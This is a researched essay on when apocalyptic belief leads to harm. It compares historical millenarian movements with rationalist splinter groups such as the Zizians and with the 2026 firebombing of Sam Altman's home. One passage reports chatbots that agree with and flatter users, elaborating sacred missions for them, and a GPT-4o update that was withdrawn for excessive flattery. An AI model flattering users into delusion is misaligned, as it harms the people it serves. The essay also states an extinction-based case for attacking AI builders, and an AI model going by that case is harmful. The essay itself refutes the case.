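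### When belief turns destructive

Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), a history of medieval and Reformation movements that ends with Münster, emphasizes social conditions. Prophecies of the last days always circulated, but Cohn argued that they became revolutionary among people whom economic change had cut off from village, guild and kin, usually after a disaster such as plague or famine. A prophet then gave these people an explanation for their misery and a special part in ending it.

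Münster is not an independent test of this account, because Cohn based it partly on that case. The Xhosa, whom Cohn's book does not cover, fit it well. They had suffered military defeat, overcrowding and an epidemic, and Peires writes that the same belief would have "starved on the scepticism" of prosperous people. Aum fits it badly. Japan was among the richest countries in the world when the movement grew, and its recruits included graduates in science and medicine. Dislocation therefore makes such a movement more likely, but a prosperous society can produce one too. Dislocation is also far more common than mass destruction.

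Every group of this kind has what Wessinger calls an "ultimate concern", a goal that matters more to its members than anything else. She suggests that a group that expects catastrophe is likely to turn violent if it both feels persecuted and sees itself failing to reach its goal. "Fragile" groups, such as Aum, suffer from internal weaknesses as well as outside opposition. The clearest example is Peoples Temple, an American church that had moved to Jonestown in Guyana. In 1978, its leader was addicted to drugs and defectors were leaving with a visiting congressman. Members killed the congressman, and then more than 900 people died by murder and suicide.

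Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, calls groups "assaulted" when they suffer violence because the authorities think them dangerous. Her example is the Branch Davidians, a Christian group near Waco, Texas, which federal agents raided in February 1993 and then besieged for 51 days. The siege strengthened the group's beliefs because its leader, David Koresh, had foretold an attack by the forces of evil. Wessinger reports that negotiators persuaded 35 people, 21 of them children, to come out in the first 24 days. But each time adults left, the FBI's tactical team punished those still inside by cutting the electricity or blasting them with noise. Seventy-six people died in a fire during the final assault. Wessinger thinks it likely that the group became "fragile" in its last minutes and that members set the fire to fulfill a prophecy.

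In 1996 the FBI had a chance to apply her advice when it faced the Montana Freemen, an armed group that wanted to overthrow the federal government and restore what it saw as God's law. Wessinger and other scholars urged the agents to keep the siege quiet, use mediators who understood the group's beliefs and offer terms that its members could accept without giving up their cause. After 81 days the Freemen came out, telling themselves that they would continue the fight in court. The outcome is encouraging, but it is one case, the scholars had an interest in its success, and Wessinger grants that cutting off the electricity may have helped.

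Her account explains the change in Aum, but she developed it by comparing Aum with Jonestown, so Aum can't be used to test it. Münster partly supports it. The Anabaptists faced real persecution, and their rule became harsher after the first prophecy failed, but they had already expelled their neighbors by then. Among the Xhosa, most of the cattle-killing after August 1856 was a response to a goal that seemed to be slipping away, as she would predict. But the first slaughter came from hope, and the deadliest thing believers did was destroy their own food. Her account covers when groups become violent, so it leaves out the harm that peaceful people do to themselves by preparing for a world that never comes.

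### Most end-time groups harm nobody

A list of disasters is a poor sample of end-time movements, because reporters and historians write about groups that kill and few people hear of the rest. It seemed to Wessinger that every news story she read about religion and violence involved end-time beliefs, but J. Gordon Melton, a historian of new religions, kept reminding her that such movements are not necessarily violent. A high share of violent religious groups may expect the end even if only a tiny share of end-time groups turn violent.

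The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002) cites a report that 35% of Americans, or roughly 70 million adults, believed the Apocalypse would come at some point. In the American cases Wessinger lists from 1978 to 1997, about 1,040 members died, including children. Counting all of them as violent, which is unfair to many, would give fewer than two per 100,000 believers. That figure is too low for committed groups, because most people who expect an apocalypse someday never join such a group. Calculating a proper rate would require a count of all the groups that set themselves apart to wait for the end, which nobody has.

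Peaceful end-time movements are easy to find. From 1908 Annie Besant, the British head of the Theosophical Society, a spiritual movement based in India, announced that a messiah called the "World Teacher" would speak through a boy named Jiddu Krishnamurti. In 1929 Krishnamurti, by then an adult, rejected the role and dissolved the order that had formed around him. There were no deaths, and Besant kept her belief. A Confucian movement in Korea teaches that the perfect society began in 1988, and works toward it by running etiquette camps for children. Jacqueline Stone, a scholar of Japanese religion, calls a related pattern "managed millennialism", in which believers expect salvation soon enough for their efforts to matter, but not so soon that they neglect their ordinary duties.

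Some groups stay peaceful even under the pressures that Wessinger names. The Millerites, American Protestants who expected Christ to return in 1844, were mocked and saw the date pass without his return. Jehovah's Witnesses have endured failed dates and, in Nazi Germany, imprisonment. Neither group turned to violence. Wessinger now says that believers facing failure may resort to violence, especially if their theology predicts it, but need not. This is more accurate than her earlier claim but much less useful for prediction. Expecting the end is a weak predictor of whether a group will hurt anyone. Stronger warning signs are a leader whose authority depends on the date, a ban on leaving, and crimes already committed.

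Counting only violence understates the harm, because a family that gives away its savings and later goes back to work leaves little trace. Yet a famous disaster also makes it too easy to discredit people who are nothing like its victims. Kros reports, for example, that in 2021 South Africa's energy minister, Gwede Mantashe, warned that blocking development in the Eastern Cape, where campaigners opposed an oil survey by Shell, would be "our second Nongqawuse".

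### What could carry over to predictions about AI

Cohn defined this kind of belief as the expectation of a salvation that is shared, on earth, soon, total, and brought about by supernatural powers. The hope that AI will end disease and want can meet every part of that definition except the supernatural one, and such beliefs can be dangerous without it. Robbins and Palmer's *Millennium, Messiahs, and Mayhem* (1997) describes militias and survivalists who had already adopted end-time thinking without its religion. The deadliest movements that Wessinger discusses were political ones that believed in progress. Mao's Great Leap Forward, meant to industrialize China within a few years, caused about 30 million deaths by starvation, and the Khmer Rouge's attempt at something similar in Cambodia killed about two million people. In both cases the believers ran a state, while Aum, which had its own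 weapons program but no state, killed far fewer people. This suggests that officials who expect superintelligence soon could do more damage than any commune, and so could a ruler's endorsement of the belief, as Sarhili's did.

A second condition that could carry over is the feeling of having nothing to lose. Xhosa owners found it easier to kill cattle they expected to lose anyway. A student who believes AI will make every degree worthless by 2030 can drop out for the same reason. If the forecast is wrong, the student will be worse off, but can recover far more easily than a family without cattle or grain.

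Predictions are also risky when the outcome depends on everyone's cooperation. Nongqawuse's followers turned on their neighbors because they believed that anyone who kept their cattle could prevent the resurrection for all. People who think a single laboratory could kill everyone by building superintelligence have a similar reason to see those who refuse to stop as a threat. One important difference is that evidence can bear on whether a given machine would be dangerous, and most people who hold this view ask governments for laws and treaties. But the view still makes it hard to let others go their own way.

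Wessinger's two conditions can also arise without religion. If preventing extinction is someone's ultimate concern, then every more capable model looks like failure, and ridicule or arrest can feel like persecution. Trying to prevent a catastrophe does not by itself keep people peaceful. Some Catholic visionaries' followers try to avert the end by praying the rosary, but Wessinger also classes the Holocaust as an attempt to avert an imagined catastrophe, because the Nazis believed that Jews would destroy Germany unless Germans killed them first. People who warn about AI blame a technology and the companies that build it, a far narrower target than an entire people, but those companies' employees could still be attacked, including at home.

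Other conditions apply less well to beliefs about AI. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American group, killed themselves because they believed they were leaving for a better existence aboard a spacecraft. Someone who expects AI to end all human life, with nothing after it, gains nothing by dying early. A pessimist also lacks Asahara's motive for making the prophecy come true, since a forecaster who wrongly predicts extinction loses some reputation but survives. That motive is more likely among optimists, who might accept great risks to bring about the new world sooner, and among founders who have raised money by promising transformative AI by a certain date.

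Technical forecasts are also open to correction by people who do not share the belief, whereas nobody outside Nongqawuse's circle could question the spirits. But revising a forecast does not by itself protect anyone. The Xhosa prophets revised theirs repeatedly, and each time they called for more cattle to be killed. The danger depends on whether people respond to a missed date by lowering their confidence or by demanding a greater sacrifice.

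## How closed groups form around beliefs about AI

The rationalist community of the San Francisco Bay Area has given rise to several closed groups whose members believed their work was enormously important. The community grew up around the Sequences, a long series of blog posts by Yudkowsky on how to think more clearly. Many of its members expect AGI very soon and think it will lead to human extinction unless people make heroic efforts to prevent that. Police and prosecutors link its most notorious offshoot, a small group that outsiders call the Zizians, to six violent deaths.

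In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025, Ozy Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Some of these groups seem to have harmed nobody. Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to such groups, including former partners and clients. Brennan is a rationalist, so they were probably franker than they would have been with a reporter, but Brennan is not a detached observer.

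### How a closed group takes hold

People who think humanity is about to go extinct may find it hard to care about ordinary careers such as nursing. Few people have the skills to do technical research on AI safety or to shape policy, and those who lack them may attach themselves to any project that seems likely to help. Many also blame themselves for being unable to help. Those who believe that only depression or poor concentration keeps them from helping to save the world may think almost any amount of time or money is worth spending on a cure, so a group that offers one can ask nearly anything of them.

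Members also have a reason to ignore outside advice. They think most of society is badly wrong about AI, and rationalists have been right before when others were wrong. Brennan cites their early warnings about AI and their views on Covid when others were saying masks didn't work. Some people then decide they can't trust the experts, find they can't work out the answers alone either, and look for someone who seems to know better. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of the groups, told Brennan that such people "outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

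Dependence on the group can grow out of sensible arrangements. Leverage Research, an independent research organization in the Bay Area, had its researchers live together because it saved money. It also provided meals and transport, handled their mail and looked after them when they had mental health crises. Researchers mostly dated and made friends within the organization. Some who left found themselves helpless in the wider world.

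By that point few people are around to tell a member that an idea is wrong. Brennan points out that four believers and no critics are enough to make nonsense look like common knowledge. According to Brennan, Brent Dill, who led a camp called Black Lotus at the Burning Man festival, used this effect deliberately. When a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill asked several others what they thought and sent the one who agreed with him to talk to the objector.

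Moral limits can be the last to weaken. Consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its results, is common among rationalists. On this view, if humanity's survival is at stake, it outweighs any lie or injury. Brennan therefore recommends "ethical injunctions," rules against acts such as murder that people follow even when they have a very good argument for breaking them.

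### The Zizians

Outsiders named the Zizians after Jack LaSota, who blogged as Ziz and whom authorities describe as their leader. According to Newsday, LaSota's lawyers say that she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult. Most of the known members are young computer scientists. Brennan calls them vegan anarchist transhumanists. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Duncan adds that the group began living on tugboats. They had fallen out with other rationalists by November 2019, when police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest against a rationalist group's event in Sonoma County, VTDigger reports. Several people told Brennan that a new Zizian would typically disappear from the internet for a few months and then appear in the news as a murder suspect.

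The group shared the wider community's fear of AI. Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Courtroom tensions flare as ‘Zizian’ cult murder case nears trial* describes its members as radical vegans and computer experts who claim that AI is a danger to humanity. But Brennan blames the violence on an idea from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose.

In standard decision theory, an agent weighs the consequences of each act as the choice comes up, so a person who meets an armed mugger hands over the wallet. Yudkowsky and others developed alternatives, partly to understand how a superintelligence might reason. In these versions, an agent chooses a general policy and takes into account that others may predict it. Someone known never to give in to threats will receive fewer of them, so refusing can be the better policy even if one particular refusal turns out very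 badly. Brennan describes the Zizians as holding an obscure version in which one should always escalate when threatened.

The reasoning works only if the other side can predict the policy and is deterred by it. A landlord or a police officer who has never heard of the theory won't be deterred, and the policy then starts the fights it was meant to prevent. An argument for refusing to give in also does not by itself justify escalating.

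In February 2026, WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven members of the group were in jail in three states awaiting trial. The table lists the deaths and charges.

| Date | Place | Who died | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, a member of the group | Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao, over an attack on their landlord, Curtis Lind, and Borhanian's death during it |
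| December 31, 2022 | Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle Zajko, with first-degree murder and conspiracy |
| January 17, 2025 | Vallejo, California | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder, with capital murder |
| January 20, 2025 | Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group | Teresa Youngblut, with Maland's murder |

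Lind survived the 2022 attack, and prosecutors say he shot Borhanian in self-defense. Courthouse News' *Judge confirms trial date for ‘Zizian cult' murder case* (2025) reports that Leatham and Dao are charged with attempted murder. Lind would have been the main witness against them. Open Vallejo (2025) reports that prosecutors accuse Snyder, a 22-year-old Oxford-trained computer scientist, of lying in wait for Lind, the 82-year-old landlord, and stabbing him to stop him from testifying. The prosecution's key backup witness is losing his memory, and the courts have postponed Leatham and Dao's trial several times. Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty.

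Three days after Lind's death, border agents stopped Youngblut and Bauckholt on a Vermont highway. Prosecutors say that Youngblut opened fire on Maland and that another agent then wounded Youngblut and killed Bauckholt. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Prosecutors also accuse Michelle Zajko of lying to a gun dealer to buy firearms and later giving Youngblut one that was used in the shooting. Youngblut had no trial date as of late June 2026.

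The newest case is in Pennsylvania, where prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko that same month, three and a half years after her parents died. The district attorney, Tanner Rouse, said that there is no "smoking gun" and that investigators do not think she acted alone (VTDigger 2026). A neighbor's camera had recorded a car arriving and a voice shouting what sounded like "Mom." A few hours earlier, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, Zajko's mother, Rita, had texted her to apologize for the rift between them and got no reply. Zajko denies any part in their deaths and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

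Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings. The Banner describes her exact role in the group as unclear and says she faked her death in 2022. Police arrested her with Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, in western Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found the three living in box trucks. All three face state gun, drug and trespassing charges, and LaSota faces a federal charge of possessing a gun as a fugitive. Her lawyer told the federal judge in March 2026 that she might be unfit to stand trial, and the judge ordered an evaluation. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported on November 12 that LaSota would represent herself. None of the killings appears to have led to a verdict by then.

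### How much the beliefs explain

Many academics who study abusive groups treat the beliefs as secondary and think the real control comes from threats, lack of sleep, isolation or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that this was untrue of their own groups. Brennan agrees, and is emphatic that the Zizians turned violent because their decision theory called for escalation. Members had argued for that theory seriously and coherently for years before any violence. Snyder also seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so she had little opportunity to coerce him.

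This evidence is weaker than Brennan makes it sound. Brennan concedes that the Zizians have no former members to interview and that anything said about their inner life is speculative. People who left the other groups may also prefer to blame ideas, since that is less humiliating than admitting a friend manipulated them. If the charge is true, Snyder's case counts against an explanation based only on coercion, but people with no interest in decision theory also kill witnesses to protect their friends.

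Even if Brennan is right about the decision theory, that theory is not a forecast about AI. None of the dead worked on AI, and the disputes were with a landlord, a witness, two parents and border agents. The district attorney in Pennsylvania said it was hard even to speculate about a motive. Fear of AI probably brought the members together, because it was one of the main concerns of the community where they met. It may also have made their quarrels feel momentous. A person familiar with the group told Brennan that it gave them a story in which they mattered and were justified in standing up for themselves, and could put a gunfight with the police on the same level as an argument about the dishes. But an eviction or a traffic stop would have threatened them just as much if they had expected superintelligence in a hundred years.

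Like the Zizians, members of Leverage Research felt that they were among the most important people who had ever lived, but they were not violent. The philosopher Geoff Anders founded the organization in 2011, and its members tried to build a complete theory of psychology, which they called Connection Theory. In "charting," they diagrammed how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together. In "belief reporting," a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. Later the researchers came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and they called these processes "demons." Many came to believe literally in the occult. Eventually the organization split into factions that fought each other with rituals.

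Brennan's interviewees blamed no single person for this. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be unable to sleep because of panic attacks from her own sessions. Within the organization, groups with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly healthy, while those that spent ten hours at a time analyzing each other did not. Because each group kept its research secret, the healthier ones couldn't act as a check on the rest.

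Isolation and a sense of world-historical importance can do serious psychological harm without leading to bloodshed, as they did at Leverage. Leverage probably avoided violence partly because its theories did not tell members to meet threats with force, and partly because its researchers were not on the run. Authorities allege that LaSota faked her death to escape charges from the 2019 protest, and a fugitive has reason to see every police officer as a danger. That fear resembles the sense of persecution that Wessinger found in violent religious groups.

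Black Lotus's leader, Dill, mattered far more. He taught that people are selfish and always deceiving themselves and each other, and one former member thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual boundary violations or the pressure to take drugs. Others had good memories of the camp, and one said it worked beautifully when Dill was absent. Dill also persuaded some people that he was an extraordinary genius who would achieve great things once he stopped being depressed, and that any sacrifice for his recovery was therefore worthwhile. That argument resembles the one about AI, with Dill's future achievements in place of the survival of humanity.

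The most useful comparison is Benton House, the first rationalist group house. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined the community, and he believed completely in its mission. He got out of bed each morning by telling himself that the future of the observable universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to charities that work on AI safety and global health. Members of the house learned to drive, found jobs and played games that tested their judgment. They had the same belief about the stakes as the troubled groups, and at least one of them was as vulnerable, but their days were full of tasks at which they could visibly succeed or fail. The house is good evidence that the belief alone does not produce an abusive group, though one success is not proof, and people who did badly there may not have talked to Brennan.

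The role of drugs and mental illness is harder to assess. The drug charges in Maryland concern LSD, and one of Brennan's interviewees described groups that take a lot of MDMA behind blackout curtains, but nobody has shown that drugs played a part in any of the killings. The Zizians also tried to keep one half of the brain awake while the other slept, which probably harmed their judgment. LaSota's lawyer said that LaSota could not follow the proceedings and had accused a judge of belonging to an organized crime ring. LaSota disputed that she was unfit, and a lawyer's motion is not a diagnosis. Brennan reports that many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, traumatized or short of money, and that transgender people whose families had cut them off were especially likely to join. Such people benefit more from a group that takes them in, and so lose more by leaving it.

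These cases suggest that forecasts about AI attract recruits and give them a reason to endure hardship, but that the amount of harm depends more on whether members can leave, how they spend their days and whom they listen to. Violence seems to depend on more specific beliefs about enemies and threats.

### Whether the rationalist movement is to blame

Critics blame the wider movement. The journalist Max Read argues on a podcast that rationalism created the environment for the Zizians. Duncan argues more broadly that a community devoted to clear thinking produced stories of salvation and abusive psychological experiments, and that the public should know this when its members ask to be trusted on AI. He describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 where nearly five hundred people, some of whom work for organizations that build AI or try to contain it, sang and listened to readings as the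 lights went out one by one. At the darkest point, the organizer, Raymond Arnold, told them he didn't think humanity was going to make it.

Brennan accepts part of the charge. The Sequences implicitly promise that readers who learn to think better can solve all their problems and join a small elite that will determine humanity's future. That promise is false and appeals most to people with desperate problems. Several of Brennan's interviewees said the posts contained the raw material for a cult. The movement also prizes "taking ideas seriously," which means acting on everything a belief implies, and admires people who break rules to reach their goals, both of which are dangerous when the idea is wrong.

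The counterargument is that the rationalist community is large and mostly ordinary. Brennan describes it as remarkably functional. Yudkowsky has kept out of community-building, has friends who disagree with him and discourages isolation. The Zizians were protesting against other rationalists three years before the first death, and in 2023 an anonymous website warned the community about them. One of Brennan's interviewees suspects that abuse and murder are no more common among rationalists than elsewhere, but attract more interest when they involve an unusual philosophy.

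Settling that last point would require knowing how many rationalists there are and how often comparable communities produce such groups. Duncan's ceremony is poor evidence for his case, because attendees spent an evening together, could gather around a firepit afterward if they were upset, and then presumably went back to work. If anything, it resembles the ordinary religious life that keeps most believers in an apocalypse out of trouble. The Sequences' promise is better evidence, since it plausibly attracted the people whom abusive groups later recruited. That makes the movement partly responsible for how it treats newcomers, which is a much lesser charge than being responsible for the killings.

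Expelling or shunning a group can also isolate its members further. Brennan found that people from Leverage had to justify their employer whenever they went to a party, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with outsiders who might have helped them. Warning people about a group protects potential recruits but can have the same effect on members. Brennan advises friends to stay in contact without attacking the group or making the member defend it. Brennan would also tell newcomers how unlikely they are to get a job in AI safety, and that their lives are worthwhile without one.

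### Groups that await a benevolent AI

Hopeful beliefs about AI have also produced groups, though much milder ones. In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future, whose stated purpose was to promote the worship of a godhead based on AI. He told Wired in 2017 that people would lose control of the planet to something far more intelligent, and that the church should help make the handover peaceful. He hoped the machine would respect humans as its elders and take care of them. The church seems never to have held regular services. Levandowski closed it and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization. In 2023 he said he was reviving the church. Terasem, a movement that the American entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt helped found, encourages people to record their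 memories and personality in detail so that future software can bring them back.

These groups have asked little of their members. A member of Terasem can keep a job, a family and a bank account while filling in a digital diary, and can leave freely. Hope does not make these groups safe, since Aum Shinrikyo also promised its followers a perfect society. A hopeful group would become more dangerous if it taught that the new world would come only when members gave up their possessions, or that particular people were preventing it.

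Some spiritual circles that look similar grow out of conversations with chatbots. In May 2025 Miles Klee reported in Rolling Stone on people whose partners had come to believe that a chatbot was awake or had revealed a sacred mission to them. Others with similar experiences have found each other online and exchange mystical texts that their chatbots wrote. The conversations drive these beliefs, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its user can elaborate for hours on whatever the user suggests. Someone with no opinion about when AGI will arrive can be drawn in, and the company that runs the chatbot can reduce the danger by changing it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. These harms come from using AI and would occur even if nobody expected it to transform the world.

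## How belief in extinction can lead to violence

The firebombing of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco on April 10, 2026, appears to have been connected to a forecast about AI, whereas none of the killings linked to the Zizians clearly was. Daniel Moreno-Gama, the 20-year-old Texan accused of the firebombing, had been writing for months that AI was likely to wipe out humanity. Tens of millions of Americans tell pollsters that they expect the same, but almost none of them attack anyone, so an attacker must hold some further belief.

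### The argument for an attack and where it fails

A frightened person could turn to violence if they believe that superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone, that a small number of publicly known people are building it, that protest and lobbying have failed to stop them, and that there is little time left. Killing a few people to save eight billion would then look like self-defense.

Veilleux-Lepage (2026), in *Beyond Misuse*, an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out that a person who fears extinction is angry about a harm that has not happened yet. The motive for violence therefore depends entirely on whether the threat seems credible and whether lawful ways to prevent it seem unavailable. Other grievances about AI do not depend on a forecast in this way.

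Most people would reject the argument because murder is wrong, whatever its results. But it also fails for someone who cares only about results, first because it is overconfident. Even Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and puts the risk of extinction within ten years at more than one in ten, is describing a terrible risk that is far from certain. The attacker must be right about the danger, who is responsible, what the attack will achieve and the lack of alternatives. Someone who is 80% sure of each of these four claims, and has independent reasons for each, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true.

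On this reasoning, an attack does good only to the extent that it lowers the chance of extinction. Even if extinction is otherwise certain, an attack may not lower that chance at all, because the people an attacker might target are also replaceable. Several companies in the United States and China are building advanced AI, and if one lost its chief executive, a successor would take over the same engineers and computers. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a 17-year campaign against people he saw as representatives of industrial society, and industrial society continued.

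Violence has sometimes slowed a technology. Veilleux-Lepage cites research on the Swing Riots of 1830, when English farm workers smashed threshing machines and delayed their spread in the affected counties. Animal-rights extremists have driven some scientists out of their field. But these effects were local, and a person who fears superintelligence needs its development to stop everywhere, which would require governments to act.

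Attacks also make it harder for peaceful campaigners to persuade governments. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. She was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress at the time of the attack on Altman's home. She told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she then had to divide her time between that work and questions about the suspect. If attacks make regulation less likely, they raise the risk of extinction, and the more certain attackers are that unregulated AI will kill everyone, the worse their attacks are by their own standards.

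The public does not always recoil from violence. After Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, was killed in December 2024, an Emerson College poll found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing at least somewhat acceptable. But people who approve of an attack cannot pass laws, and officials have a strong reason not to be seen rewarding one.

The claim that peaceful means had failed was also wrong in April 2026. According to Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, $98 billion worth of data center projects were stopped or delayed between March and June 2025. Five months after the attack, Jacob Coxon's public post about leaving Anthropic was enough to prompt members of Congress to call for action.

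### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Moreno-Gama lived in a Houston suburb, attended community college and worked part-time at a pizzeria, according to Newsday (2026). Between January and March 2026 he published six long posts on Substack. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), published after his arrest, describes one in which he predicted human extinction and blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for risking it. In the same post he praised a type of person he called the Warrior, who is willing both to die and to kill for his ideas.

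Moreno-Gama may also have been inspired by the killing of Thompson. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that, in a podcast interview months before the attack, he suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing Thompson.

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, gives the government's account of what happened on April 10. Shortly before 4 a.m., Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's property, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. About an hour and a half later, he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt at either place.

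He was carrying a document about AI and "our impending extinction." According to Villalobos, he wrote in it that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" because he was urging others to commit such crimes. If he wrote this, he probably did not think one death would be enough and hoped for imitators.

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged Moreno-Gama with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, along with six other offenses. Rodriguez, Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *If I am going to advocate for others to kill*, report that the state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors added an explosives charge, which carries up to 20 years, and an unregistered firearm charge, which carries up to 10. The chief federal prosecutor in San Francisco said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the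 evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

The defense gives a different account. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he had been in "an acute mental health crisis" and that the case was "a property crime at best," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that at a bail hearing that month, Ward said the defendant had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, replied that he had planned the attack for weeks and complained that the defense had blacked out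 most of the doctor's report. The judge accepted that the defendant might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

In June police were looking for a young woman who they thought might have helped him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). She had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, which is thin evidence of a conspiracy. On July 8 the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which sends a defendant to treatment instead of trial, but his lawyer said the defense was not seeking it for now. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) gives August 19 as the date of the preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. Neither court appears to have reached a verdict since.

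Mental illness and careful planning can go together, so both accounts may be partly right. It is harder to say whether the attack would have happened without the belief. Moreno-Gama might have fixated on something else if nobody had been predicting extinction, but a great many people with psychosis never hurt anyone. His choice of target, though, followed from what he had been writing. Altman at first linked the attack to a critical profile of him in The New Yorker, but that is less likely because the profile had come out only days earlier, after all six of the Substack posts. On the evidence so far, the belief probably determined whom he attacked, and his illness and the example of Mangione may help to explain why he acted when nearly everyone else who shares the belief does not.

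### Questions for PauseAI and Stop AI

The attack drew attention to two groups with similar names. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023, and Elmore's American group is a separate organization with the same aim. PauseAI acknowledged in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. In one from December 2025, he wrote that midnight was close and "it's time to actually act." A moderator replied that the group would ban anyone who called for violence. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and attended none of its events. It banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, which was standard practice after a ban, but stopped once the group realized that investigators might need them.

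Stop AI has had more contact with violence. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after Elmore expelled them from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place because callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people." Goldman reports that he had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing in mid-April 2026. Kirchner seems to have feared more than extinction. According to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, he had said in an earlier press release that he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced humans in science and jobs.

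Stop AI replied that it had removed both founders in 2025 and had always been nonviolent. It also said that Moreno-Gama had once joined its online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there several months before the attack.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of both groups, accepts that Elmore never advocates violence but blames the groups' talk of doom. She told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalize anxious young people "even without explicit calls for violence." Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies violence against technology, answered that critics too easily confuse people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it is wrong to blame an attack on the mere existence of such groups.

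Weiss-Blatt has a point about the ideas. Moreno-Gama's stated reason for violence depended on the prediction of extinction, and he could have absorbed that prediction from people who abhor violence. The evidence against the groups themselves is weak. He posted fewer than two messages a month on PauseAI's server, and as far as anyone has shown, all he was told about violence on either forum was that it would get him banned. Most of this information comes from the groups, which have an obvious interest in how they appear, though investigators can check the messages.

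PauseAI also claims that organized, peaceful movements prevent violence, because without them frightened people would act alone with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise told Goldman that her group gives people "something other than violence to do." This is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and the evidence from the two cases is mixed. Moreno-Gama hardly took part in any movement, which fits PauseAI's claim. But Kirchner had been organizing nonviolent protests since 2024 by the time he allegedly threatened to kill people.

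### Violence with other motives

Several other incidents took place within a few months of the attack on Altman's home. The table lists those Lubrano describes, along with the two in San Francisco.

| Date | Place | Alleged act | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | San Francisco | Threat against OpenAI staff | Opposition to AGI |
| Early 2026 | Berlin | Sabotage of the power supply by a group called Vulkangruppe | Hostility to the technological system |
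| Early April 2026 | Rome | Planning of terrorist acts by a man whom police arrested | Kaczynski's ideas |
| April 6, 2026 | Indianapolis | Shooting at a councilman's home | Opposition to a data center |
| April 6, 2026 | Near Bourges, France | Sabotage of electrical facilities by an anarchist cell | Hostility to technology and the arms industry |
| April 10, 2026 | San Francisco | Firebombing of Altman's home | Fear of extinction |

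In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman, and left a note that read "No Data Centers." Less than a week earlier, Gibson had supported a data center in his district that residents opposed because of its effects on the environment and the neighborhood. People can be angry about those effects without believing in superintelligence, so the shooting could have happened with the same technology and without the belief. It therefore does not count as a harm of expecting transformative AI.

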